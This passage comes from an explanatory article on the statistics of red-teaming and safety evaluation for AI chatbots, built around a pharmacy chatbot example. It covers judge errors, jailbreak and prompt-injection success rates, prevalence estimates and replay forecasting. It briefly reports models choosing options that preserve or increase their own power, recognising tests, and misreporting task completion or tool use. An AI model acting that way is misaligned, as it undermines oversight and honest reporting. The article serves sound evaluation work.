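That interval is too narrow because it treats five answers to the same question as independent evidence. If 16 of the questions failed every time and the rest never did, the repeats would add no information. The team would effectively have 400 observations, and the interval would run from 2.1% to 5.9%. The real uncertainty probably lies between these extremes, and the bootstrap can estimate it. A program draws 400 questions at random from the list, allowing repeats, keeps each question's five answers together and recalculates the failure rate. It does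 this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

With 2,000 answers to collect, asking 2,000 different questions once each would usually estimate the average failure rate more precisely than asking fewer questions several times each. Some questions are still worth repeating, because engineers need to know whether the model fails on them every time or only occasionally.

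When software searches for attacks, the team has to repeat the whole search. Mitra ran each search three times from different random starting points. On one model, the success rates for copyright violations were 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%, so the average of 25% is far from all three. Three runs per model are also too few to establish a difference between two models by the usual statistical standard, which requires that a result would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those separate the high results completely from the low ones, so even a perfect separation would arise by chance 10% of the time.

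### Microsoft's automated measurement

*A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Microsoft that automates most of these steps. Experts on a particular harm write templates that tell a language model what sort of user to play. One template describes a person who, while searching the web with a chatbot, mentions having read about some topic and asks for more information. A program fills in the topic from a list. The language model then plays that user in a conversation with the system under test.

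Another language model evaluates each conversation using guidelines in which the experts define the harm, give examples and state what counts as a defect. In the published tests, GPT-4 both simulated the user and evaluated the conversations.

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training (2024)*, Microsoft's report on a family of small language models, uses this method. The judge scored most kinds of harm from 0 (none) to 7 (severe). The defect rate at a threshold of 3, or DR-3, is the share of conversations that scored 3 or higher. For the smallest model, Phi-3-mini, DR-3 was 0.7% when the simulated user asked it to continue harmful text and 10% when asked to summarise such text. Its rate for jailbreaks was 12.3%, but that was a DR-1, which counts even the mildest harm, so these figures don't show that jailbreaks were a bigger problem than summaries.

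The pharmacy's defect rate depends just as much on the threshold. Suppose 300 of its 2,000 answers score 1 or higher on its own scale, 80 score 2 or higher, and 20 score 3. The rate is then 15%, 4% or 1%. The team counts scores of 2 and above as failures, and it should keep that threshold after seeing the results.

Magooda and colleagues stress that their failure rates are relative. A rate of 0% means only that the system failed none of the tests in the current set. The method is better for comparing two systems, or two versions of one system, on the same tests. One of three anonymous models reproduced protected song lyrics in 45.8% of the relevant tests, compared with 17.9% for each of the other two. Those two also had identical rates for books and for news, and the researchers suggested that the tests may be too coarse to tell them apart.

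The researchers also checked the judge, GPT-4, by having it and human reviewers rate 266 answers from 1 to 5 for how closely each stuck to the documents provided. Their scores were identical 60% of the time, within one point 80.5% of the time and within two points 93.6% of the time. The last figure is weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because a judge that gave every answer a 3 would always be within two points.

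Simulated users are another weakness, as Magooda and colleagues acknowledge. A language model playing a pharmacy customer may write full, polite sentences, while a real customer types an incomplete question on a phone and doesn't mention the other tablets they take.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge can miss real failures, and it can flag acceptable answers. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. If the pharmacy knows both, it can correct its observed rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

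true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, an observed failure rate of 4% is corrected to (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.88, or about 2.3%.

The correction is so large because acceptable answers far outnumber real failures, and even a low error rate on them produces many false alarms. If 2.3% of the 2,000 answers are real failures, there are about 45 of them, and the judge catches 41. It also flags 2% of the 1,955 acceptable answers, which adds 39 false alarms. Nearly half of the 80 flags are therefore wrong.

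At higher failure rates, the judge's mistakes make the measured rate too low instead of too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true failure rate at which false alarms and missed failures cancel out. For the pharmacy's judge, that rate is about 17%. If half of all answers were failures, the judge would flag only 46% of all answers.

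To estimate sensitivity and specificity, the pharmacist labels a set of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. As with PyRIT's overnight run, the set has to include answers that the judge passed. The testers' log is another useful source of real failures.

These labels bring uncertainty of their own. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/a + t² × Se(1 − Se)/f] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

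Here p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, n the number of test answers, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The numbers of acceptable answers and failures the pharmacist has labelled are a and f. If a and f are both 100, the 95% interval for the pharmacy's true rate runs from zero to about 5%, which is almost useless. With 1,000 acceptable answers and the same 100 failures, it narrows to between 0.9% and 3.7%. Labelling more failures would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarms when failures are rare. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

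The formula treats the 2,000 test answers as independent, so the pharmacy's real interval is somewhat wider. The corrected rate can also be negative, as it would be if the judge had flagged only 1% of answers, fewer than its expected false alarms. The team would then report zero as its estimate, but would still need the upper end of the interval to see how high the true rate might be.

### When the correction fails

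The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is a standard measure of a judge's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Poor judges need the correction most, but it is least reliable for them because dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the labels.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines another danger: reusing one set of human labels for several models. This saves a lot of work, but it relies on the judge making the same mistakes on each model's answers. Fiedler tested two judges on two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's quality score was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. When Fiedler used shared labels to correct both models' results, one comparison ranked the models in the wrong order with high confidence.

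The pharmacy could make this mistake when it checks a repair. Suppose the team cuts the true failure rate from 2.3% to 1%, but the repaired chatbot mentions medicines in a more cautious style that the judge misclassifies more often. If the specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.96, the judge flags 4.9% of answers, up from 4%. Correcting with the old labels gives a rate of just over 3%, so the team would report an increase even though the true rate had more than halved. Fresh labels for the repaired version would prevent this.

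Red teaming produces outputs that are unusually difficult to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety (2026)* compared automated safety judges with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of four models under several kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. To save effort, the researchers collected human labels only for outputs that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers considered only 1,437 of these flagged outputs harmful. Labelling only flagged outputs excluded most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result describes hard cases rather than all outputs. But the attack success rate depends on how those hard cases are judged.

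*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of an answer could add up to 0.24 to the share of harmful outputs that a judge missed. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two common judges on nearly 5.3 million outputs and found that their results differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models.

Repeated attempts make a false alarm much more likely. Suppose the chatbot never fails on a certain question, and a tester asks it 50 times. A judge with a specificity of 0.98 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of flagging at least one answer, if its mistakes are independent. If the tester counts a single flag as a success, they will then record a break that never happened. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this pattern in an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt. In one comparison, this attack had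 the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

Using a panel of judges does not reliably solve the problem, because the same study found kinds of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The study recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. For the pharmacy, the easiest fix is to have the pharmacist read all 80 flagged answers, which takes less than an hour and a half. This removes the false alarms but does not find the failures that were never flagged.

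### Rates per attempt and per campaign

A per-attempt rate is the share of single tries that succeed, and a per-campaign rate is the chance of at least one success in a stated number of tries. The distinction matters for attackers because they can keep trying, whereas a customer who asks about painkillers usually asks once.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports on a red-teaming contest that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to the models and broke them 157,308 times. Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, so 2.8% of attempts succeeded overall. Attempts succeeded most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%) and least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%).

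If each attempt independently had only a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent. Models comply with some forbidden requests much more readily than others, and some testers are much better than others. Successive messages often belong to the same conversation, and testers reuse methods that work. In the November contest, only 1,179 participants broke any model, although participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If attempts were independent and 2.8% succeeded, anyone who sent that many messages would almost certainly have broken a model. Some of those who failed may have sent only a few messages before leaving. But the successful participants averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that many of them were repeating what worked. So 95% is probably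 too high for a typical attacker and too low for an expert.

Tests that vary the number of tries show the same effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older Anthropic model on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt injections. The last column of the table shows the results we would expect if the tries were independent.

| Number of tries | Observed success | If tries were independent |
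|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The average success rate for a single try is not enough to calculate the risk over many tries. If every one of 100 attacks works 4.7% of the time, nearly all of them will succeed at least once within 100 tries each. If ten work 47% of the time and the other 90 never work, the average is still 4.7%, but only those ten will ever succeed. Real sets of attacks fall somewhere between these extremes.

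Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to estimate it. They try each harmful request n times and use the spread of results to estimate how the chance of success varies between requests. They assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The success rate after a larger number of tries, N, is then approximately

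1 − (1 − success rate after n tries) × (n/N)^α,

where α describes how many requests have a very small but real chance of success. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in tries reduces the share of requests that still hold out by the same factor. For Claude Opus 4.5 that share fell from 66.4% after ten tries to 37% after 100, a factor of 0.56. If the pattern continued, about 21% would hold out after 1,000 tries.

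In their own tests, Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The method assumes that repeated tries at the same request are independent, so it suits automated attacks better than attacks by people who learn from earlier tries. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single try but overtook it by the fifteenth.

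Sometimes it matters whether an attack works every time. *The Great Pretender (2026)* counts an attack as successful only if all of its attempts succeed, so a high success rate means the attack is dependable. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 3% chance of succeeding in all five.

A success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In another contest, Gray Swan recorded 4,389 successes from 64,844 submissions, or about 7%. The models had produced 606,345 replies, so the rate per reply was 0.7%. The organisers also required each attack to work in several test cases. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections? (2026)* explains the difference for a contest on the same platform, where participants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. A rate per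 submission therefore leaves out most attempts that the attacker could see had failed.

A failure rate per chat and a success rate across many chats can both be accurate and still give opposite impressions. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports one violation in every 25 chats from tests of AI agents, and an attack success rate of 100%. The first figure is the rate for a single chat, and the second is what the attackers achieved with all of their chats together.

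### When two rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of rates is meaningful only if the rates describe quantities worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published claim that one jailbreaking method was far better than another, with a success rate of 89% against 31%. The method that scored 31% had one try per request, while the other had 392, because the researchers sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings and picked the most promising. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

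Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repeating requests without a jailbreak. In an earlier study, 31% of the unaltered requests had succeeded on Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, when each was tried once. With 50 tries per request, at a setting that makes answers more random, they reached 83%. The best of the earlier study's 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% with about 50 tries, though with a slightly different judge. Researchers who report a best-of-50 success rate for a new attack should first show that it beats repeating the unaltered request 50 times.

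The judge's errors can distort a comparison even when both sides get the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge tends to miss failures for one system and raise false alarms for the other. The observed failure rates are therefore 46% and 60% respectively, and the systems appear to differ by 14 points. The researchers recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each kind of attack.

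The failure rate also depends on the environment in which a system works. VentureBeat reports results from the documentation of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

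The same caution applies to results from different years. In a month-long contest in spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The figure for November 2026 is 2.8%, but the models, participants and forbidden behaviours were different, and attackers may have become more skilled. Models could have become much safer, slightly safer or no safer at all. Even within the tracker, an attempt in the November contest is a single message, while an attempt on the chemical weapons benchmark can apparently run over several.

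The pharmacy can avoid most of these problems when choosing between two models for its chatbot. It gives both models the same 400 questions, instructions, filters and number of tries, and the pharmacist labels a sample of each model's answers to check the judge. The team then compares the models question by question, because some questions are hard for any model and that variation could otherwise hide a difference between the two.

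The team still has to choose the rate that fits the harm. For an honest customer who asks about painkillers, it should compare models by their failure rate on a single try. For a person trying to talk the chatbot into revealing somebody else's prescription, it should compare the chance of at least one success in, say, 100 tries, since one success is enough. A dishonest seller who hides instructions in a product description gets a new try with every customer who asks about the product and profits each time the instructions work, so the average success rate across those customers matters most. The best model on one of these measures may not be the best on the others.

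## Estimating how often a harm will occur in real use

The pharmacy's fixed test measures how often the chatbot fails on questions designed to make it fail. Before launch, the team also needs to know what share of customers is likely to get dangerous advice, and that rate may be thousands of times lower.

Microsoft warns in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* that its red team's percentages are inflated because the prompts were meant to draw out harmful responses. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its "challenging prompts", which come from real conversations that its models handled badly.

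*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compares failure rates on challenging prompts with those in ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5.4 gave disallowed answers to 16.9% of the challenging prompts about graphic violence and 0.0% of those about non-violent crime. In real traffic the two rates were similar, at 13.7 and 11.4 per 100,000 replies, so a test rate can't be converted into a real one with a fixed discount. The size of an improvement can also differ between tests and traffic. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the rate of hateful answers fell more than sevenfold on the challenging prompts but only by about half in traffic.

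### Adding up the kinds of use

Prevalence depends on what people use the system for and how often it fails at each of those things:

prevalence = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₖfₖ,

where each s is the share of conversations of one kind and f is the failure rate within that kind. If 0.2% of the pharmacy's conversations touch on dosing while discussing an order, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 3% of those, then 60 conversations in a million fail.

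The other kinds of conversation count too. The table continues the example with invented figures.

| Kind of conversation | Share | Failure rate | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order question that touches on dosing | 0.2% | 3% | 60 |
| Direct medical question | 1% | 0.5% | 50 |
| Everything else | 98.8% | 0.01% | 99 |
| Total | 100% | | 209 |

Almost half of the failures come from conversations that no tester would consider risky. If the team eliminated the dosing failures, 149 failures per million would remain.

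Each failure rate has to come from typical conversations of its kind. The pharmacy's 400 test questions probably include too many awkward ones, so their failure rate would overstate the first row. The uncertainties in the share and the failure rate also multiply. If the share in that row could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.4%, and the failure rate from 1% to 4%, the row's estimate could be anywhere from 10 to 160 failures per million conversations.

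Each category's share of requests can also change while the model stays the same. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports from OpenAI's data that practical advice has become the largest category, at 28.1%. A model that gave bad advice at a constant rate would do more harm as people asked for more advice. At the pharmacy, a flu season that doubled the number of dosing questions would double the failures in the first row.

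The failure rate also depends on whether it is measured per conversation or per customer. At 209 failures per million conversations, a customer who has 20 conversations a year has about a 1 in 240 chance of at least one failure that year, if the conversations are independent.

Prevalence is the right measure for only some harms. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's shift towards reporting rates in real traffic, and does not much mind if a determined user can extract hateful statements, as long as such output is rare in practice. That seems right for hateful statements, but prevalence would be a poor way to judge help with a biological weapon, where one success could matter more than a million harmless conversations.

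### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the team tries 1,000 ordinary conversations and none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the test rules out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Over 10 million conversations, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures.

After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate in the "everything else" row is no higher than 0.01%, the pharmacy would need 30,000 conversations without a failure. Reading them at a minute each would take the pharmacist 500 hours.

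The limit holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Asking 200 questions five times each does not count as 1,000 independent trials, and a test in English that finds no failures sets no limit on the failure rate for customers who write in Polish. A judge that misses one failure in ten raises the limit to about 0.33%.

The same arithmetic gives the sample size needed to see a rare failure. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the example of a failure with a true rate of 0.003%, which has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. Someone still has to notice the failure when it appears. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed that their automated audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times. The audit found none.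 Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only those that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. A failure just below that rate would still occur more than 280 times in 10 million conversations.

### Forecasting from a small test

A test with no failures contains more information than the 3/n rule uses, because some requests come closer to causing a failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this closeness as an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to a given request shows the unwanted behaviour. For example, a model might comply with a harmful request once in 10,000 answers. Researchers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers, or calculate the probability of one particular answer directly from the model.

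Most of the danger usually lies in the few requests with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that Q(n) tends to grow in a regular way:

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−b),

where C and b are constants that they estimate from the ten highest values in the test. Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks −log Q(n) by the same factor.

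Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the worst one in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst one in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of requests grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000. A probability of 10⁻¹·⁸ means a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, and the testers can forecast this even though they may never have seen a harmful answer.

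Jones and colleagues also use the same curve to forecast the chance of at least one failure when each request gets a single answer. This chance can be high even if no single request is especially likely to cause a failure. For example, if 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

The main experiments concerned harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models and their base models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve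 to all the requests.

But the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Most of these experiments also measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, because that takes little compute, but a model can convey the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed on more than half of its tries.

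Jones and colleagues also tried the method on behaviour that can occur without an attacker. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then tested whether any of them would lead a model to choose an option that increased its own power or kept it running. For individual questions, the method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The questions were multiple-choice, so the model might behave differently when free to act.

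The method assumes that the requests in the test and in real use come from the same source. That assumption fails when attackers learn from refusals or customers start using the chatbot for something new. The curve depends on only ten values, so one unusual request in the test can shift it considerably. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated beyond a thousand times the size of the test, whereas popular models handle billions of requests a day. They expect the pattern to continue at that scale, but nobody has tested it there. For the pharmacy, the forecast would be most useful as a warning that a chatbot with no harmful responses in the test will probably produce some in real use.

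### Measuring failures in real traffic

Once a product is in use, the team can sample real conversations. But if 209 in a million fail, a random sample of 2,000 will probably contain no failures. Teams therefore usually use software called a classifier to sort a much larger number of conversations, and have people review the ones it flags.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that when real cases are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, as they nearly did with the pharmacy's judge. Suppose 100 conversations in a million contain dangerous advice, and a classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1,000 others. The pharmacist can read all 1,090 flagged conversations and throw out the false alarms.

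The ten missed conversations are harder to count because they are scattered among nearly 999,000 that the classifier passed. If the pharmacist reads 1,000 of those at random and finds no failures, the 3/n rule still allows for about 3,000 missed failures. The review is therefore consistent with anything from 90 to about 3,090 failures per million. The pharmacist can get a better estimate by reading more of the conversations that the classifier nearly flagged and weighting the results. If the pharmacist reads one in ten of these, each failure found counts as ten.

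Classifiers miss some serious cases. OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated its severity. OpenAI also notes that a request can look ordinary on its own but very different after earlier signs of distress. Reviewers therefore need to see the preceding conversation as well as the message.

Human review is slow, and reviewers disagree. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, and the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

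Privacy rules limit what a company can sample. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details. They excluded ChatGPT's temporary chats, business accounts and access through other companies' software. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with attached files, so their rates describe only the remaining traffic. People may well use temporary chats for the subjects they find most sensitive, in which case the sample would underrepresent those subjects.

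### OpenAI's mental health estimates

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of sensitive conversation and the effects of an update to its GPT-5 model. The first kind involves possible signs of psychosis or mania. The second involves suicide. Here the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The third is emotional reliance, which means potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT, for example at the expense of relationships or obligations.

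| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users in a week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in unsatisfactory replies in real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Satisfactory replies on hard test cases, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with the older GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

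Even these small percentages represent a lot of people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million for February 2026, which would raise this to 1.35 million if the share had not changed. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

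These people did not necessarily receive bad replies. The first two rows of the table are the shares of use in the prevalence formula. OpenAI did not publish the matching failure rates in traffic, only how far they had fallen since the version of GPT-5 released in August. A 65% fall could be from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, with ten times as many people affected in the first case.

On the hard test cases, unsatisfactory replies fell by 89% for psychosis and mania, 61% for suicide and 94% for emotional reliance. For two of the three, the improvement looked considerably greater on the test than in real traffic. OpenAI also warned that small changes in how it measures such rare events could significantly change the estimates.

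Williams and colleagues reported some of the missing failure rates in July 2026, for the versions of GPT-5 that reason at length before answering. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide in 3.7 replies per 100,000, and mirrored, reinforced or escalated delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 per 100,000. It encouraged unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT in 32.1 per 100,000, up from 12.6 under GPT-5.2.

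Dividing these rates by the shares from October does not show how often ChatGPT fails people in distress. For emotional reliance, dividing 32.1 per 100,000 by 30 per 100,000 would give an impossible failure rate of 107%. The October figure counts users' messages that show attachment, while the later one counts replies that encourage it, including replies to users who have shown none. The models and the sampled traffic also differ.

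### Replaying old conversations before release

Williams and colleagues collected these rates to check a method for predicting them. They took random messages from recent ChatGPT traffic, each with the conversation leading up to it, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, they ran the same grader on its real conversations. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

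OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast were 10 failures per 100,000, the real rate would typically be between about 7 and 15. When the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted the direction 12 times out of 13, compared with 7 times for the challenging prompts.

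Replays also make it harder for a model to recognise a test, and recognising one can change how it behaves. When asked whether conversations were tests, GPT-5.2 said yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and nearly all conventional tests.

The method did less well against a simple baseline, which assumed that each failure would stay as common as it had been under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, which is encouraging, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

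Some forecasts were badly wrong. The replays predicted 10.6 replies per 100,000 that encouraged emotional reliance, a third of the actual rate. The largest error, a factor of 21, was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, which engineers can reduce. They estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

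OpenAI does not expect replays to measure harms that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, so OpenAI describes replays as an addition to red teaming. It has kept using them and included a section of replay-based forecasts in its safety report on GPT-5.6.

The pharmacy could replay last month's conversations through a repaired chatbot before switching it on. Before the first launch it has no conversations to replay, but it could use customers' emails to the help desk, or run a trial with a few hundred customers and a pharmacist watching. People write differently to a help desk than to a chatbot, so the trial would probably give better estimates.

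### What outsiders can estimate

Researchers outside a company can replay public conversations. The best-known collection, WildChat, contains a million chats from 2023 and 2024 by people who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 of these, and their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent traffic. They also used the public chats to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, and were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

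The average error is surprisingly small for old data, but some errors were large. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were far larger for agent-related failures, such as claiming to have finished a task, because WildChat is mostly short chats. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

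OpenAI's researchers also had advantages that outsiders lack. They ran the models with all the safeguards used in ChatGPT and could check the results against private traffic. Their grader also saw the models' private reasoning, although hiding it made the predictions only somewhat worse on average. An outsider who tests a model through its developer interface may be testing a different system, and can't find out how far off the estimate is.

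Outsiders can also combine their own failure rates with published shares of use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) draws on aggregated data that the company releases about individual users, and Rijo's figures show how broad the published categories can be. Suppose a researcher tests ChatGPT on a realistic set of questions about medicines and finds that it gives dangerous advice 0.1% of the time. To estimate how often this happens across all requests, the researcher needs to know what share of them concern medicines, but the published figure covers practical advice as a whole. The estimate is about 3 failures per million requests if medicines make up 1% of the advice category, and 28 if they make up 10%.

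## Fixing a failure and testing the fix

The pharmacy's testers reported four failure modes, two of which have obvious fixes. Someone replaces the outdated leaflet, which more model training would not have corrected, and the login team starts working on a way to distinguish two people who share an account. The other two failures, the dosing advice and the false refund promises, come from the model itself, so the team has to choose where to intervene.

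### Where a fix can go

The table compares six places to make a fix. The times are rough estimates for a company like the pharmacy.

| Place | Time to apply | How widely it generalises | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Minutes to hours | To any case the model recognises as similar, but only in this product | Other answers, if the model applies the instruction too broadly |
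| Input or output filter | Hours for a list of words, weeks for a trained filter | From a few exact phrases to a whole class of attacks | Legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Training data and further training | Weeks to months | Often to new wordings, and to every product that uses the model | Other abilities and other safety behaviour |
| Limits on tools and permissions | Hours to days | To every attack that needs the blocked action | Legitimate tasks that need the same action |
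| Product change | Days to months | To everything that passes through the changed part | Convenience, and software that relied on the old design |
| Withdrawal of a feature | Minutes, if there is an off switch | Completely, while the feature stays off | Everything useful that the feature did |

System instructions are the text that a product sends to the model with every conversation. Teams often change them first because doing so takes little effort. When Anthropic tested its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, it found that they had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and saw room for improvement in child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by updating the instructions on claude.ai, its own chat site. But other companies that build on the same models write their own instructions, so such a fix doesn't automatically reach their customers.

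Further training changes the model itself. In *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, Microsoft's developers turned the red team's findings into training examples. One stage trained the model to imitate good answers, and another trained it to favour the better of two answers. The developers added each new set of examples to whichever stage worked better, mixed with ordinary training data. They also checked every new version for general quality, because training aimed at one behaviour can change others.

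However, retraining a leading model is so expensive that safety training often lags months behind the newest jailbreaks, while a developer can update a separate filter much more often (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025, *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*). The pharmacy rents its model and may not be able to retrain it at all.

Limits on tools work differently because they don't make the model any harder to trick. Suppose an attacker can trick the chatbot into cancelling someone's order. If the ordering software requires the customer to press a button before it cancels anything, the trick fails however the attacker words it, and honest customers lose a few seconds. But the same weakness could still cause harm through any other tool the chatbot controls.

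Teams can also combine a quick fix with a lasting one. The new login process won't be ready for a month, so the pharmacy could immediately stop the chatbot from showing order details and send customers to the ordinary order page until then.

### Testing the fix

Suppose the engineers add a filter to fix the dosing advice. They start by repeating the original conversations, which takes more tries than people tend to expect. If a question used to fail 4% of the time, they need 74 clean answers in a row before the chance of seeing such a run with no real improvement drops below 5%.

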